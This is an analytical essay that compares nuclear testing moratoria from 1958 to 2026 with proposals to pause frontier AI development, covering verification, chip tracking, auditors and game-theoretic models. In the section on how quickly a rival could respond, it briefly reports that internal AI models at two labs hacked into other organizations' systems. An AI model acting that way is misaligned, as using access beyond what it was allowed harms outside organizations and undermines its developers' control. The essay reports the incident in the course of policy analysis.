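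According to Harvard's Belfer Center, each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but clear enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. The most unusual part of the plan was continuing without a reply from the adversary. This is also the part that best justifies the acronym, according to Russia Matters, a website about Russia and American policy.

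Persistence also separates GRIT from tit-for-tat, the rule that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Suppose that countries A and B are both testing and A stops in January. B plays tit-for-tat, so it tests in January and stops in February. If A also plays tit-for-tat, it resumes in February because B tested in January, and the two never stop at the same time. If A persists, the halt becomes mutual in February:

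| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays tit-for-tat | Halts | Tests | Halts | Tests |
| B's response | Tests | Halts | Tests | Halts |
| A follows GRIT | Halts | Halts | Halts | Halts |
| B's response | Tests | Halts | Halts | Halts |

A unilateral halt works only if the other side eventually responds. The United States tested eight days into Gorbachev's 1985 halt. A tit-for-tat player would have resumed testing at once, but Gorbachev continued the halt for a year and a half, much as Osgood recommended. Reagan never stopped testing during that time.

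### Kennedy's pledge

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy said that the United States did not propose to test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume." Like the Soviet pledge of August 1959, this pledge was conditional and had no end date, but it allowed the United States to keep testing underground.

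Fifteen months earlier, Kennedy had vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. His new pledge involved no inspection either, but it covered only tests that American instruments could detect from a distance. He also gave up little at the time, because the United States had finished its last atmospheric series in November 1962 and the Soviet Union its own that December.

Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. According to Burr and Montford, the United States had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it out of hand until the late spring of 1963. Averell Harriman, for the United States, and Lord Hailsham, for Britain, began talks in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments agreed on a text ten days later. They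 signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

### A ban without inspectors

By then the two sides were close on the number of inspections a complete ban would need. Khrushchev suggested at the end of 1962 that he might accept two or three a year. Kennedy's administration thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. But the sides had not agreed on how the inspections would work, and Khrushchev's offer soon lapsed. He told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to "introduce spies into USSR".

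Leaving out underground tests made this argument unnecessary, because governments could already detect explosions in the air and under water from outside a rival's territory. Tests in space were harder to detect in 1958, but in October 1963 the United States launched the first two Vela satellites to watch for them. The system was imperfect. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like a small nuclear explosion, and no government has admitted to one. But nobody could have run a large series of atmospheric tests in secret.

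The treaty also partly addressed the risk of a surprise return to testing, as had happened in 1961. A country may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice. Khrushchev had given two days. Three months is still much less time than the United States had needed to respond with its own atmospheric tests, so the rule would have shortened a Soviet head start without removing it.

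The drawback was that testing moved underground. The United States held 1,030 tests in all and the Soviet Union 715, according to the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. The Arms Control Association's yearly figures show that 521 of these took place by the end of 1962, so more than 1,200, or about 70 percent, came afterward. Burr and Montford write that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs had wanted this, and had made continued testing a condition of their support for the treaty.

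The treaty still did a great deal for public health, because it ended atmospheric testing by the countries that did most of it. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But with much less fallout, most people had less reason to demand a complete ban, and the superpowers did not stop underground testing for almost thirty years.

### Was 1963 an experiment in GRIT?

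The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the events of June to November 1963 were a real-life trial of this kind of theory. Kennedy announced a new attitude toward the Soviet Union in a speech and backed it with a concrete step. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming Western broadcasts and dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen. The United States then dropped its objection to the status of Hungary's delegation at the UN. Khrushchev announced that he would stop producing strategic bombers. A direct communications link between the two capitals, the test ban and American wheat sales followed. The exchange slowed in the autumn, before Kennedy's death, as some American allies and members of Congress grew uneasy.

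The moves were small and mostly alternated, as Osgood had recommended. The Belfer Center also counts the episode as a success for GRIT and says the testing halt led directly to the treaty.

Etzioni acknowledged that the early steps required little sacrifice. The United States had plenty of unanalyzed data from its recent tests, and the Soviet bombers were probably going out of production anyway. That fits a theory built on small steps, but it makes the replies harder to interpret, since governments may have been announcing steps they were already about to take.

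The timing is a bigger problem for Etzioni's reading. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban. The three leaders had been corresponding in secret for some time. Khrushchev had agreed to negotiate before he heard the pledge, so his agreement could not have been a reply to it.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also had strong reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them both. Kennedy feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons, and he hoped a ban would at least isolate China, which was close to having a bomb. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty against China too, because the two communist powers were quarreling openly. The Soviet government also worried that West Germany might get nuclear weapons.

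The 1963 case also did not test the most distinctive part of GRIT, persisting without a reply, because Kennedy never had to do so. Gorbachev did, and his halt followed Osgood's plan more closely than Kennedy's pledge had. If 1963 counts as a success for the theory, 1985–87 should count as a failure, at least at getting a rival to stop testing. Kennedy's pledge probably helped by improving the atmosphere before the talks, but the ban's narrow scope and the fear of new nuclear powers probably mattered more.

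### How testing stopped in the 1990s

Gorbachev's second testing moratorium was one of many measures he announced in response to American nuclear cuts. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in American nuclear forces, including the elimination of all ground-launched short-range weapons. Bidgood and Revill trace Bush's decision to fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Before his televised speech, Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. On 5 October Gorbachev answered with cuts of his own and a one-year halt to testing. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, extended the halt.

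Bush had not asked for a testing halt and did not match it. The United States held its last test, called Divider, on 23 September 1992. Early in October, Bush signed a spending bill that banned American tests until July 1993, though he disliked the restriction. Congress had failed to impose a halt in 1986. The bill allowed at most 15 more tests after July 1993, mainly for safety, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. The ban also stopped British testing, because Britain used the Nevada site. A tower for Icecap, a joint American and British test that was nearly ready, still stands there (Kimball 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*).

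In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the halt for another 15 months and gave up the tests that the law allowed, on the condition that no other country tested. China tested three months later, on 5 October. Clinton had the Energy Department prepare to resume testing, but he never ordered a test and kept extending the halt. France, which had stopped in April 1992, held six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China kept testing until July 1996. The American halt therefore continued even though other countries broke Clinton's condition several times. Moscow had likewise refrained from testing in April 1986, after an American test released it from its promise.

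All five powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small, which closed the gap that had allowed the American hydronuclear experiments of 1960–61. But it can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan, which never signed, tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. For the United States and Russia, the halt still depends largely on each government's own decision, as it did in 1958–61.

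### Why the second halt lasted

The end of the Cold War is the most obvious reason. By 1991 the two governments had signed a major treaty on strategic weapons and had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Moscow also badly needed money. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet official's estimate that Gorbachev's October measures would save 11 billion roubles, or about $260 million at the time.

Weapons programs also mattered, because the laboratories had much less to test without new designs. In 1985 the United States was developing a new generation of warheads and missiles. In 1991 the Soviet Union had no new strategic missiles or bombers in development, and Bush was canceling some of the American ones.

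The remaining worry was whether old warheads would still work. Since 1993 the United States has relied on a program called stockpile stewardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Scientists take warheads apart, simulate explosions on supercomputers, and run subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The program also addressed Kennedy's fear that good scientists would leave during a long halt, because it gave them demanding work that did not depend on testing.

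Monitoring had also improved. The CTBT provides for 321 monitoring stations worldwide. Of these, 170 are seismic, which happens to be about the number of posts the Geneva experts wanted in 1958. Others detect sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. The network is already operating, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls it more effective than the treaty's negotiators expected. But foreign inspectors can't visit a suspicious site at short notice until the treaty enters into force.

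These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Most of the monitoring network did not exist in 1992, so it can't explain why the halt began, but it may help explain why the halt has continued.

### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to begin testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. American sources often date the post to 30 October, because it was already the next day in South Korea, where Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. He told reporters that "with others doing testing I think it's appropriate to do so", according to Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing* (2025).

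It was unclear what he had ordered. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that some people expected nuclear explosions and others missile launches. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not include nuclear explosions (Associated Press, 2025).

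Three days later, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would meet its obligations under the CTBT but would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty held a full-scale test. He also told officials to draw up proposals on possibly preparing for tests. Like Khrushchev's 1959 pledge, this halt is conditional on others not testing, but Russia has openly begun to consider preparations.

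In private, American officials argued against explosive testing. According to CNN, a memo by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American warheads, described how it checks them without explosions. One of CNN's sources said that underground tests would take at least 36 months to produce scientifically useful data. The source said the United States could make "the ground shake" sooner, but only as a political signal. A rival that tested first could therefore gain a much longer head start than the Soviet Union had in 1961, unless it too needed years to prepare.

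The administration did not drop the idea. Kimball quotes an NNSA planning document from February 2026 that calls for carrying out Trump's directive on testing before the end of 2028. That deadline would leave just about enough time for the 36 months, but the quoted passage does not mention explosions. In August, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

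On 24 September 2026, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova marked the CTBT's thirtieth anniversary by calling Trump's instruction of 29 October 2025 a direct threat to the moratorium, the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) reported. She described it as an instruction to begin preparing for tests, which is narrower than what Trump had written. She added that Russia was still observing its own moratorium.

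Six days later, a large underground chemical explosion took place in Nevada. The NNSA (2026) said its purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

No country is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since Trump's instruction. In October the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, said that no state was openly violating the CTBT. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did, according to the broadcaster Moscow 24 (2026). On 17 November the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported a warning from Robert Floyd, head of the CTBT's organization, that a new test could set off a "domino effect".

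### The charge against China

Yeaw's case for preparing to test rests mainly on an event on 22 June 2020. In February 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion that day at Lop Nor, its former test site, and of muffling it in a large underground chamber. VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, reports that Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from a station in Kazakhstan and called it a "probable explosion". American officials put the yield at 10 tons.

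China called the charge an outright lie. According to Deep Cuts, an arms control project, Floyd said the network had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. Kimball writes that data from this network and other seismic stations are inconclusive.

The signal's size is consistent with a wide range of yields. An explosion packed tightly in rock with a magnitude of 2.75 would have a yield of about 36 tons by the magnitude formula for Nevada and about five tons by the one for East Kazakhstan, so 10 tons is plausible for a bomb packed this way. But if the chamber made the blast look about 70 times smaller, as the one in Mississippi did in 1966, the true yield would have been between about 0.4 and 2.5 kilotons. The two parts of the American charge are consistent only if 10 tons is the apparent yield or the muffling was poor. These figures are rough because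 both formulas are based on much larger explosions, and the signal may not have come from a nuclear explosion.

Even a 10-ton test would have been about 50,000 times as powerful as the largest American hydronuclear experiment of 1960–61, but still small enough to leave experts arguing about what had happened. In 1961 American officials feared secret Soviet tests and could not rule them out. They have better instruments in 2026, but the dispute is now about much smaller explosions.

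A response in kind could hurt the United States, because China has held only 45 tests and has more to learn from new ones than the United States does. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada made the same point about China and Russia at a hearing, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. Killian used similar reasoning in 1958 when he argued that a halt would protect an American lead.

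Governments have also discussed settling such disputes through monitoring. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks with Russia and China on monitoring tests of any size. Officials from the five countries met in New York in early October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That same week, the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

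### Comparing the four halts

| | 1958–61 | 1963 | 1985–87 | Since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Separate statements with different terms; often at least one power had promised nothing | No atmospheric tests as long as others refrain | Soviet promises with end dates or triggers | End dates at first, later restraint by others |
| Detectability | Good in the atmosphere, poor for small underground tests | Good | Good for most underground tests | Good except for very small tests |
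| Relative position | United States ahead; Soviet designers had a backlog | Both had finished a large series and could test underground | Soviet modernization slowing; American modernization under way | Little new in development at first; United States ahead in test data |
| Domestic support | American presidents resisted pressure to test from the Pentagon and the laboratories | Public fear of fallout; Joint Chiefs agreed on conditions | House of Representatives in favor, Reagan opposed; Soviet military uneasy | Congress imposed the American halt; Moscow needed savings |
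| Outcome | Matched; Soviet Union resumed after 34 months | Matched; treaty in eight weeks | Not matched; Soviet Union resumed after 19 months | United States matched after a year; still in force in late 2026 |

Rivals tended to match a halt when they had little to give up. In 1963 both sides could go on developing weapons underground. The United States had many new warheads to test in 1985, when it refused to stop, but few by 1992. The 1958 halt fits this pattern only in part. All three powers had just rushed through large test series, so they gave up little at first, but the Soviet Union had more to give up as its designers built up a backlog of untested designs. Better detection does not explain which halts were matched. The three powers stopped in 1958 although nobody could reliably detect small underground tests, and the United States refused in 1985 although its instruments were much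 better by then.

Bidgood and Revill reach a similar conclusion by comparing Gorbachev's 1985 halt with the exchange of cuts in 1991 and President Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. They suggest that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed when weapons development has already leveled off, and they advise governments to act when both sides are at a similar stage.

Most of their other findings are about politics. They found that governments often act alone because a problem is urgent or a joint agreement is out of reach, and that rivals then find it hard to believe they are sincere. This also depends on how a leader announces the step and on relations between the countries at the time. Domestic pressures and the leaders' standing matter too. Gorbachev was almost unknown in Washington in 1985, but by 1991 Bush had dealt with him for years. Even when an initiative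 succeeds, the other side may respond late or in an unexpected way.

Some of this fits the events of 1963 poorly. Bidgood and Revill think that rivals need a fair amount of trust to read such a signal correctly, but Khrushchev responded to Kennedy less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They also recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, whereas Osgood wanted small, reversible ones. Kennedy's pledge required little sacrifice and was easy to reverse, and a treaty followed within weeks. Gorbachev's halt of 1985 required a much larger sacrifice from his military, but the United States did not match it. Such a sacrifice may show that a government means what it says, but Reagan refused mainly because he wanted to keep testing.

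A public response can also be misleading. Nixon's decision helped lead to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale.

Bidgood and Revill warn that three American and Soviet examples are too few to support general conclusions, and they present their findings as hypotheses. Adding the halts of 1958 and 1963 would still leave a very small sample, drawn almost entirely from one rivalry. Bidgood and Revill also include a comment by Rabia Akhtar on India and Pakistan, which each declared a moratorium after their 1998 tests. Neither has tested since, although they have been through repeated crises, have no testing treaty with each other, and have kept modernizing their arsenals.

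## What do the testing moratoria show about a pause in AI development?

People who argue about pausing AI development often compare it with nuclear weapons. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter about slowing the field down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports separate comments by two signatories from OpenAI: Leo Gao likened a coming surge in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", and Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project. The testing moratoria are a closer match than the Manhattan Project because each government, like today's AI developers, could stop but had to guess whether its rival would stop too.

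### A halt that never became law

The 1958 moratorium covered underground tests as well as those above ground, and it ended in 1961, two years before the 1963 treaty, as Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) reports. The treaty banned less than the moratorium had, since it allowed underground tests. Some arguments that a short AI pause would become a permanent ban get this history wrong, claiming that the moratorium covered only above-ground tests and that the treaty later made it law.

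A temporary halt did not become a lasting one until 1992, when Congress suspended American tests in response to the Soviet and Russian halt (*Decision to End US Nuclear Testing*, 2019). People who worry that an AI pause would outlast its original term can cite that case, but the 1958 halt collapsed.

### From checking compliance to wanting a halt

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early and careful comparison, examines how governments checked compliance with nonproliferation treaties, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest system of each type had grown out of a weaker one and had no known major failure. Some weaker systems had failed. For example, inspectors looking for secret weapons programs concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed others.

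Baker was cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on AI training. The study covered only models trained on thousands of specialized chips, and concluded that verification could be made no harder than the checks nuclear inspectors had already carried out. Engineers would first have to find ways to verify what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial system early and expand it later. Baker also thought governments would accept less intrusion than in the nuclear case, because AI risks then ranked low among their security concerns.

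Baker studied verification, but better detection did not determine whether one side matched the other's testing halt. Inspectors could not have prevented the Soviet Union from openly resuming tests in 1961.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), researchers used game theory to study why a government would want to stop. They modeled superpowers choosing between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best choice depends on each side's capacity, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain the result is. Under some conditions, stopping is in a state's own interest. The researchers think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but see signs that this is changing.

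### What people are proposing

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed it. The signers did not say what the tools would be, and none promised to stop anything.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for legislation in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to hold back dangerous models. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic nevertheless delayed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, until January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

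The most ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be fatal if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on large training runs and on research toward superintelligence. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Choussat and Khoja, focuses on verification and proposes that each country send auditors into the other's leading AI companies.

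| Proposal | What would stop | Condition | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| July open letter | Not specified | International tools to be developed first | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger new model to help build later ones | None concerning China | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Anthropic's delay | Initial training of one model | None concerning rivals | January, or later if safety work lags |
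| Draft US–China agreement | Large training runs and some research | Both countries join, with verification | When superintelligence can be built safely, possibly after decades |
| Auditors inside companies | Whatever limits the two governments choose | Each side admits the other's auditors | Not specified |

In June, Anthropic described something closer to a conditional halt. Quartz (2026) reported the company as saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as a conditional, collective pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls it an "extremely complex process of AI arms control".

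Anthropic's condition has to be met before anyone stops, and on those terms the 1958 moratorium would not have happened. Eisenhower asked for much less. He stopped US tests with no inspectors in place and while the Soviet Union was still testing, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Gorbachev took a similar approach when he halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. He got American seismometers in Kazakhstan and, eventually, talks, but Reagan never halted American tests in return.

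Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants to avoid conditions altogether. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he says binding agreements between the two countries are probably impossible for now. He thinks each should reduce risks for its own sake, whatever the other does, and that they should exchange methods for testing dangerous capabilities. A government that acts on this basis sets no condition that a rival could break, but it also gives the rival no new reason to slow down.

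### Can anyone see it from outside?

A pause in AI development would be harder to verify than a nuclear testing moratorium. Distant instruments can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion, but a training run sends out no such signal. Satellites can find the large data center where it takes place, and analysts can estimate how much electricity the building uses. But they can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running experiments for the next model. The Geneva seismologists had to distinguish tests from earthquakes, while an AI inspector would have to distinguish forbidden computing from permitted computing by the same engineers on the same machines.

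This is a central objection for Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense research group. Arms control, they argue, works by counting weapons and capping the number, but a single AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and help with protein design in the evening "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that meaningful verification is almost impossible against a hostile government. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing the point about counting, which makes the point neither better nor worse.)

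The testing moratoria didn't require counting weapons. Governments agreed to stop testing but could still expand their arsenals, so the argument about counting and capping applies more to missile treaties than to moratoria. The dual use of AI models is a more serious problem for the comparison, because nuclear explosions have almost no everyday uses.

One answer is to track the chips. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which few companies can make. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would locate existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

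The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². What a numerical limit allows can change. The seismic magnitude used as the threshold in 1960 turned out to correspond to a much smaller explosion in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. In AI, better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would let the parties change the limits.

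Choussat and Khoja would rely on human auditors with read-only access to a company's messages, code and computing records. The auditors could also walk around its offices and data centers and question employees. Companies already record much of this information for their own use. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

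That is a good precedent for inspections, but it took a long time to achieve. In 1960 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year and the United States wanted 20, and these were only visits to remote sites of seismic events. Choussat and Khoja want foreign auditors stationed inside some of the world's most valuable companies. They argue that these companies already leak so many secrets that auditors would make little difference. But Khrushchev worried that inspectors would see how weak his country was, and a government whose AI laboratories are behind might have the same worry.

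*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor's blog Continuations, suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers each can build, because outsiders can already see that construction. The negotiators of 1963 made the same kind of choice when they banned only the tests that instruments could detect. They got a treaty quickly, and testing moved underground. A cap on new data centers would likewise let research continue in existing ones.

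The US has also made a small start on a monitoring system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading American developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This measure resembles the limited first step that Baker recommended, except that it gives China no access.

### What would continue during a halt?

Weapons designers kept working through the first moratorium, and their untested designs piled up until 1961. AI researchers could make much more progress during a pause, because many ideas in AI can be tested on a small scale, while a weapons designer in 1960 often needed a full explosion to test one.

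Anthropic's six-week delay applies to the initial training of one model, and the company's other research continues. Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. By contrast, if Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period it is trying out, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

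These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland is arguing for stronger measures, but the reasoning is sound. Automated research is what speeds up progress, so a short wait before a company can use a new model for research may matter more than a longer break in training.

Computing power would also keep growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root. On these assumptions, a laboratory would have 16 times as much computing power after a two-year halt and could do research four times as fast as before. The nuclear powers tested more than three times as fast after their halt as in 1957, with only a backlog of designs to draw on.

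Scher and colleagues want to prevent this by restricting research as well as training. No testing halt tried to stop physicists from calculating, so the moratoria don't show whether restrictions on research could work.

A pause would presumably allow safety research, which it would need to define. Choussat and Khoja would permit training that makes models safer as long as it does not make them much more capable. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Los Alamos faced a similar question with its hydronuclear experiments, which were meant to prevent accidents but also maintained the laboratory's skills.

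AI companies could keep their staff during a halt more easily than weapons laboratories could. Kennedy doubted that good scientists would stay at a laboratory that was waiting for permission to test, but an AI company would still have customers to serve and safety problems to work on. On balance, though, the work that continues during an AI halt would make it harder to sustain, because each year both sides would have more to gain from ending it.

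### How quickly could a rival respond?

The Soviet Union's head start over the United States in 1961–62 was nearly eight months in atmospheric testing and two weeks in underground testing. A head start lasts as long as the rival takes to notice, decide and begin. The United States knew about the Soviet tests immediately in 1961 because Moscow announced them, but it needed months to organize a test series in the Pacific.

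Staying ready to resume is easier in an AI pause than it was in a testing moratorium, but detecting that a rival has resumed is harder and would probably be the slowest step in responding. A company that has kept its chips and staff can restart training without organizing anything like a nuclear test expedition. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after internal models had hacked into other organizations' systems, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

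The effect of a one-sided pause depends on how far ahead that side is. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. The research group Epoch AI, cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

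Gan gets a longer time because a follower learns partly by copying. In the model, a follower's progress each month is:

own research + 0.106 × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term means that the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader's methods. At first, this accounts for 81 percent of its progress. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gorbachev waited 19 months for Reagan to match his halt to testing. On any of these estimates, the United States would lose its lead if it paused alone and waited that long for China.

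Gan also models a halt that both countries keep. If one secretly resumes, the other needs enough time to respond before it loses its position. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years, because growing computing power would let a secret project move faster. Deterring a secret project then takes more monitoring, and each country will accept the cost of monitoring only up to what the halt is worth to it, so cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan took several of the figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, so the dates are illustrations and not forecasts.

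The head-start model used earlier for 1961 is simpler and leads to a similar result. In that model, a side gains by resuming first when g × L > v × T, where g is the monthly gain, L is the head start in months, v is the monthly value of the halt, and T is the number of months it has left. Suppose that the United States and China have both stopped, and that the invented values are the same as before, so g starts at 3, v is 1, and both sides always expect the halt to last another 12 months. Suppose also that each side would need one month to notice a secret restart and another to respond, so L is 2, and that g doubles every year, as research speed does in Gan's model.

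| Time since the halt began | g | Gain from resuming first (g × L) | Value of the halt (v × T) | Head start at which resuming breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 | 6 | 12 | 4 months |
| 12 months | 6 | 12 | 12 | 2 months |
| 24 months | 12 | 24 | 12 | 1 month |

At first, neither side gains by resuming. After a year, the side that resumes first neither gains nor loses, and after two years it gains, even though monitoring is as good as before. To keep the halt stable, the two governments would have to stop computing power from growing, or else cut their combined time to notice a resumption and respond in half each year. This is an argument for limiting new data centers, although such a limit would not restrict research in existing ones.

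The result depends heavily on g. If a few months' lead in automated research were decisive, g would be far larger than 3 and even a short head start would be tempting. If progress slowed for other reasons, the halt could last much longer. Nobody has measured g, so it is unknown whether an AI halt could survive a head start.

### Other countries and other companies

France's tests during the first moratorium did not end it, but France was far behind the superpowers. AI rivals are closer together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. American companies are only months apart, so one that stopped alone would lose its place even sooner.

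Governments can hold outsiders back for a while because so few companies can make advanced chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over such bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years. They give this as a reason to use that control against China, but the same bottlenecks could help the United States and China keep third countries out of a race. Third countries would therefore be manageable at first but harder to restrain as a pause went on. The 1958 halt ended too soon for France to become this kind of problem.

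### Who has to agree?

Governments conducted the nuclear tests. Eisenhower could extend the halt over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, and Congress stopped testing in 1992 by attaching a ban to a spending bill. Private investors pay for AI development, so Congress can't stop it by withholding money and would have to regulate the companies.

AI companies also have more at stake than the weapons laboratories did. As the essay *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* points out, companies weren't selling nuclear weapons during the Cold War. About 40 percent of the value of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. But a brief delay doesn't necessarily frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced that it was postponing training for six weeks, although one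 day's trading is weak evidence and the delay was short.

The companies can't easily arrange a halt among themselves either. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the most useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. That support may be coming, as by early December members of Congress had put forward three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The administration has already used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. But stopping a release is easier than stopping research inside a company, because everyone can see whether a model is on sale.

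The Chinese government may have less trouble getting consent. Sheehan describes a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models that Chinese regulators have built up over four years. So in the United States, consent to an AI pause is harder to get than consent to a nuclear testing moratorium was, but in China it probably isn't.

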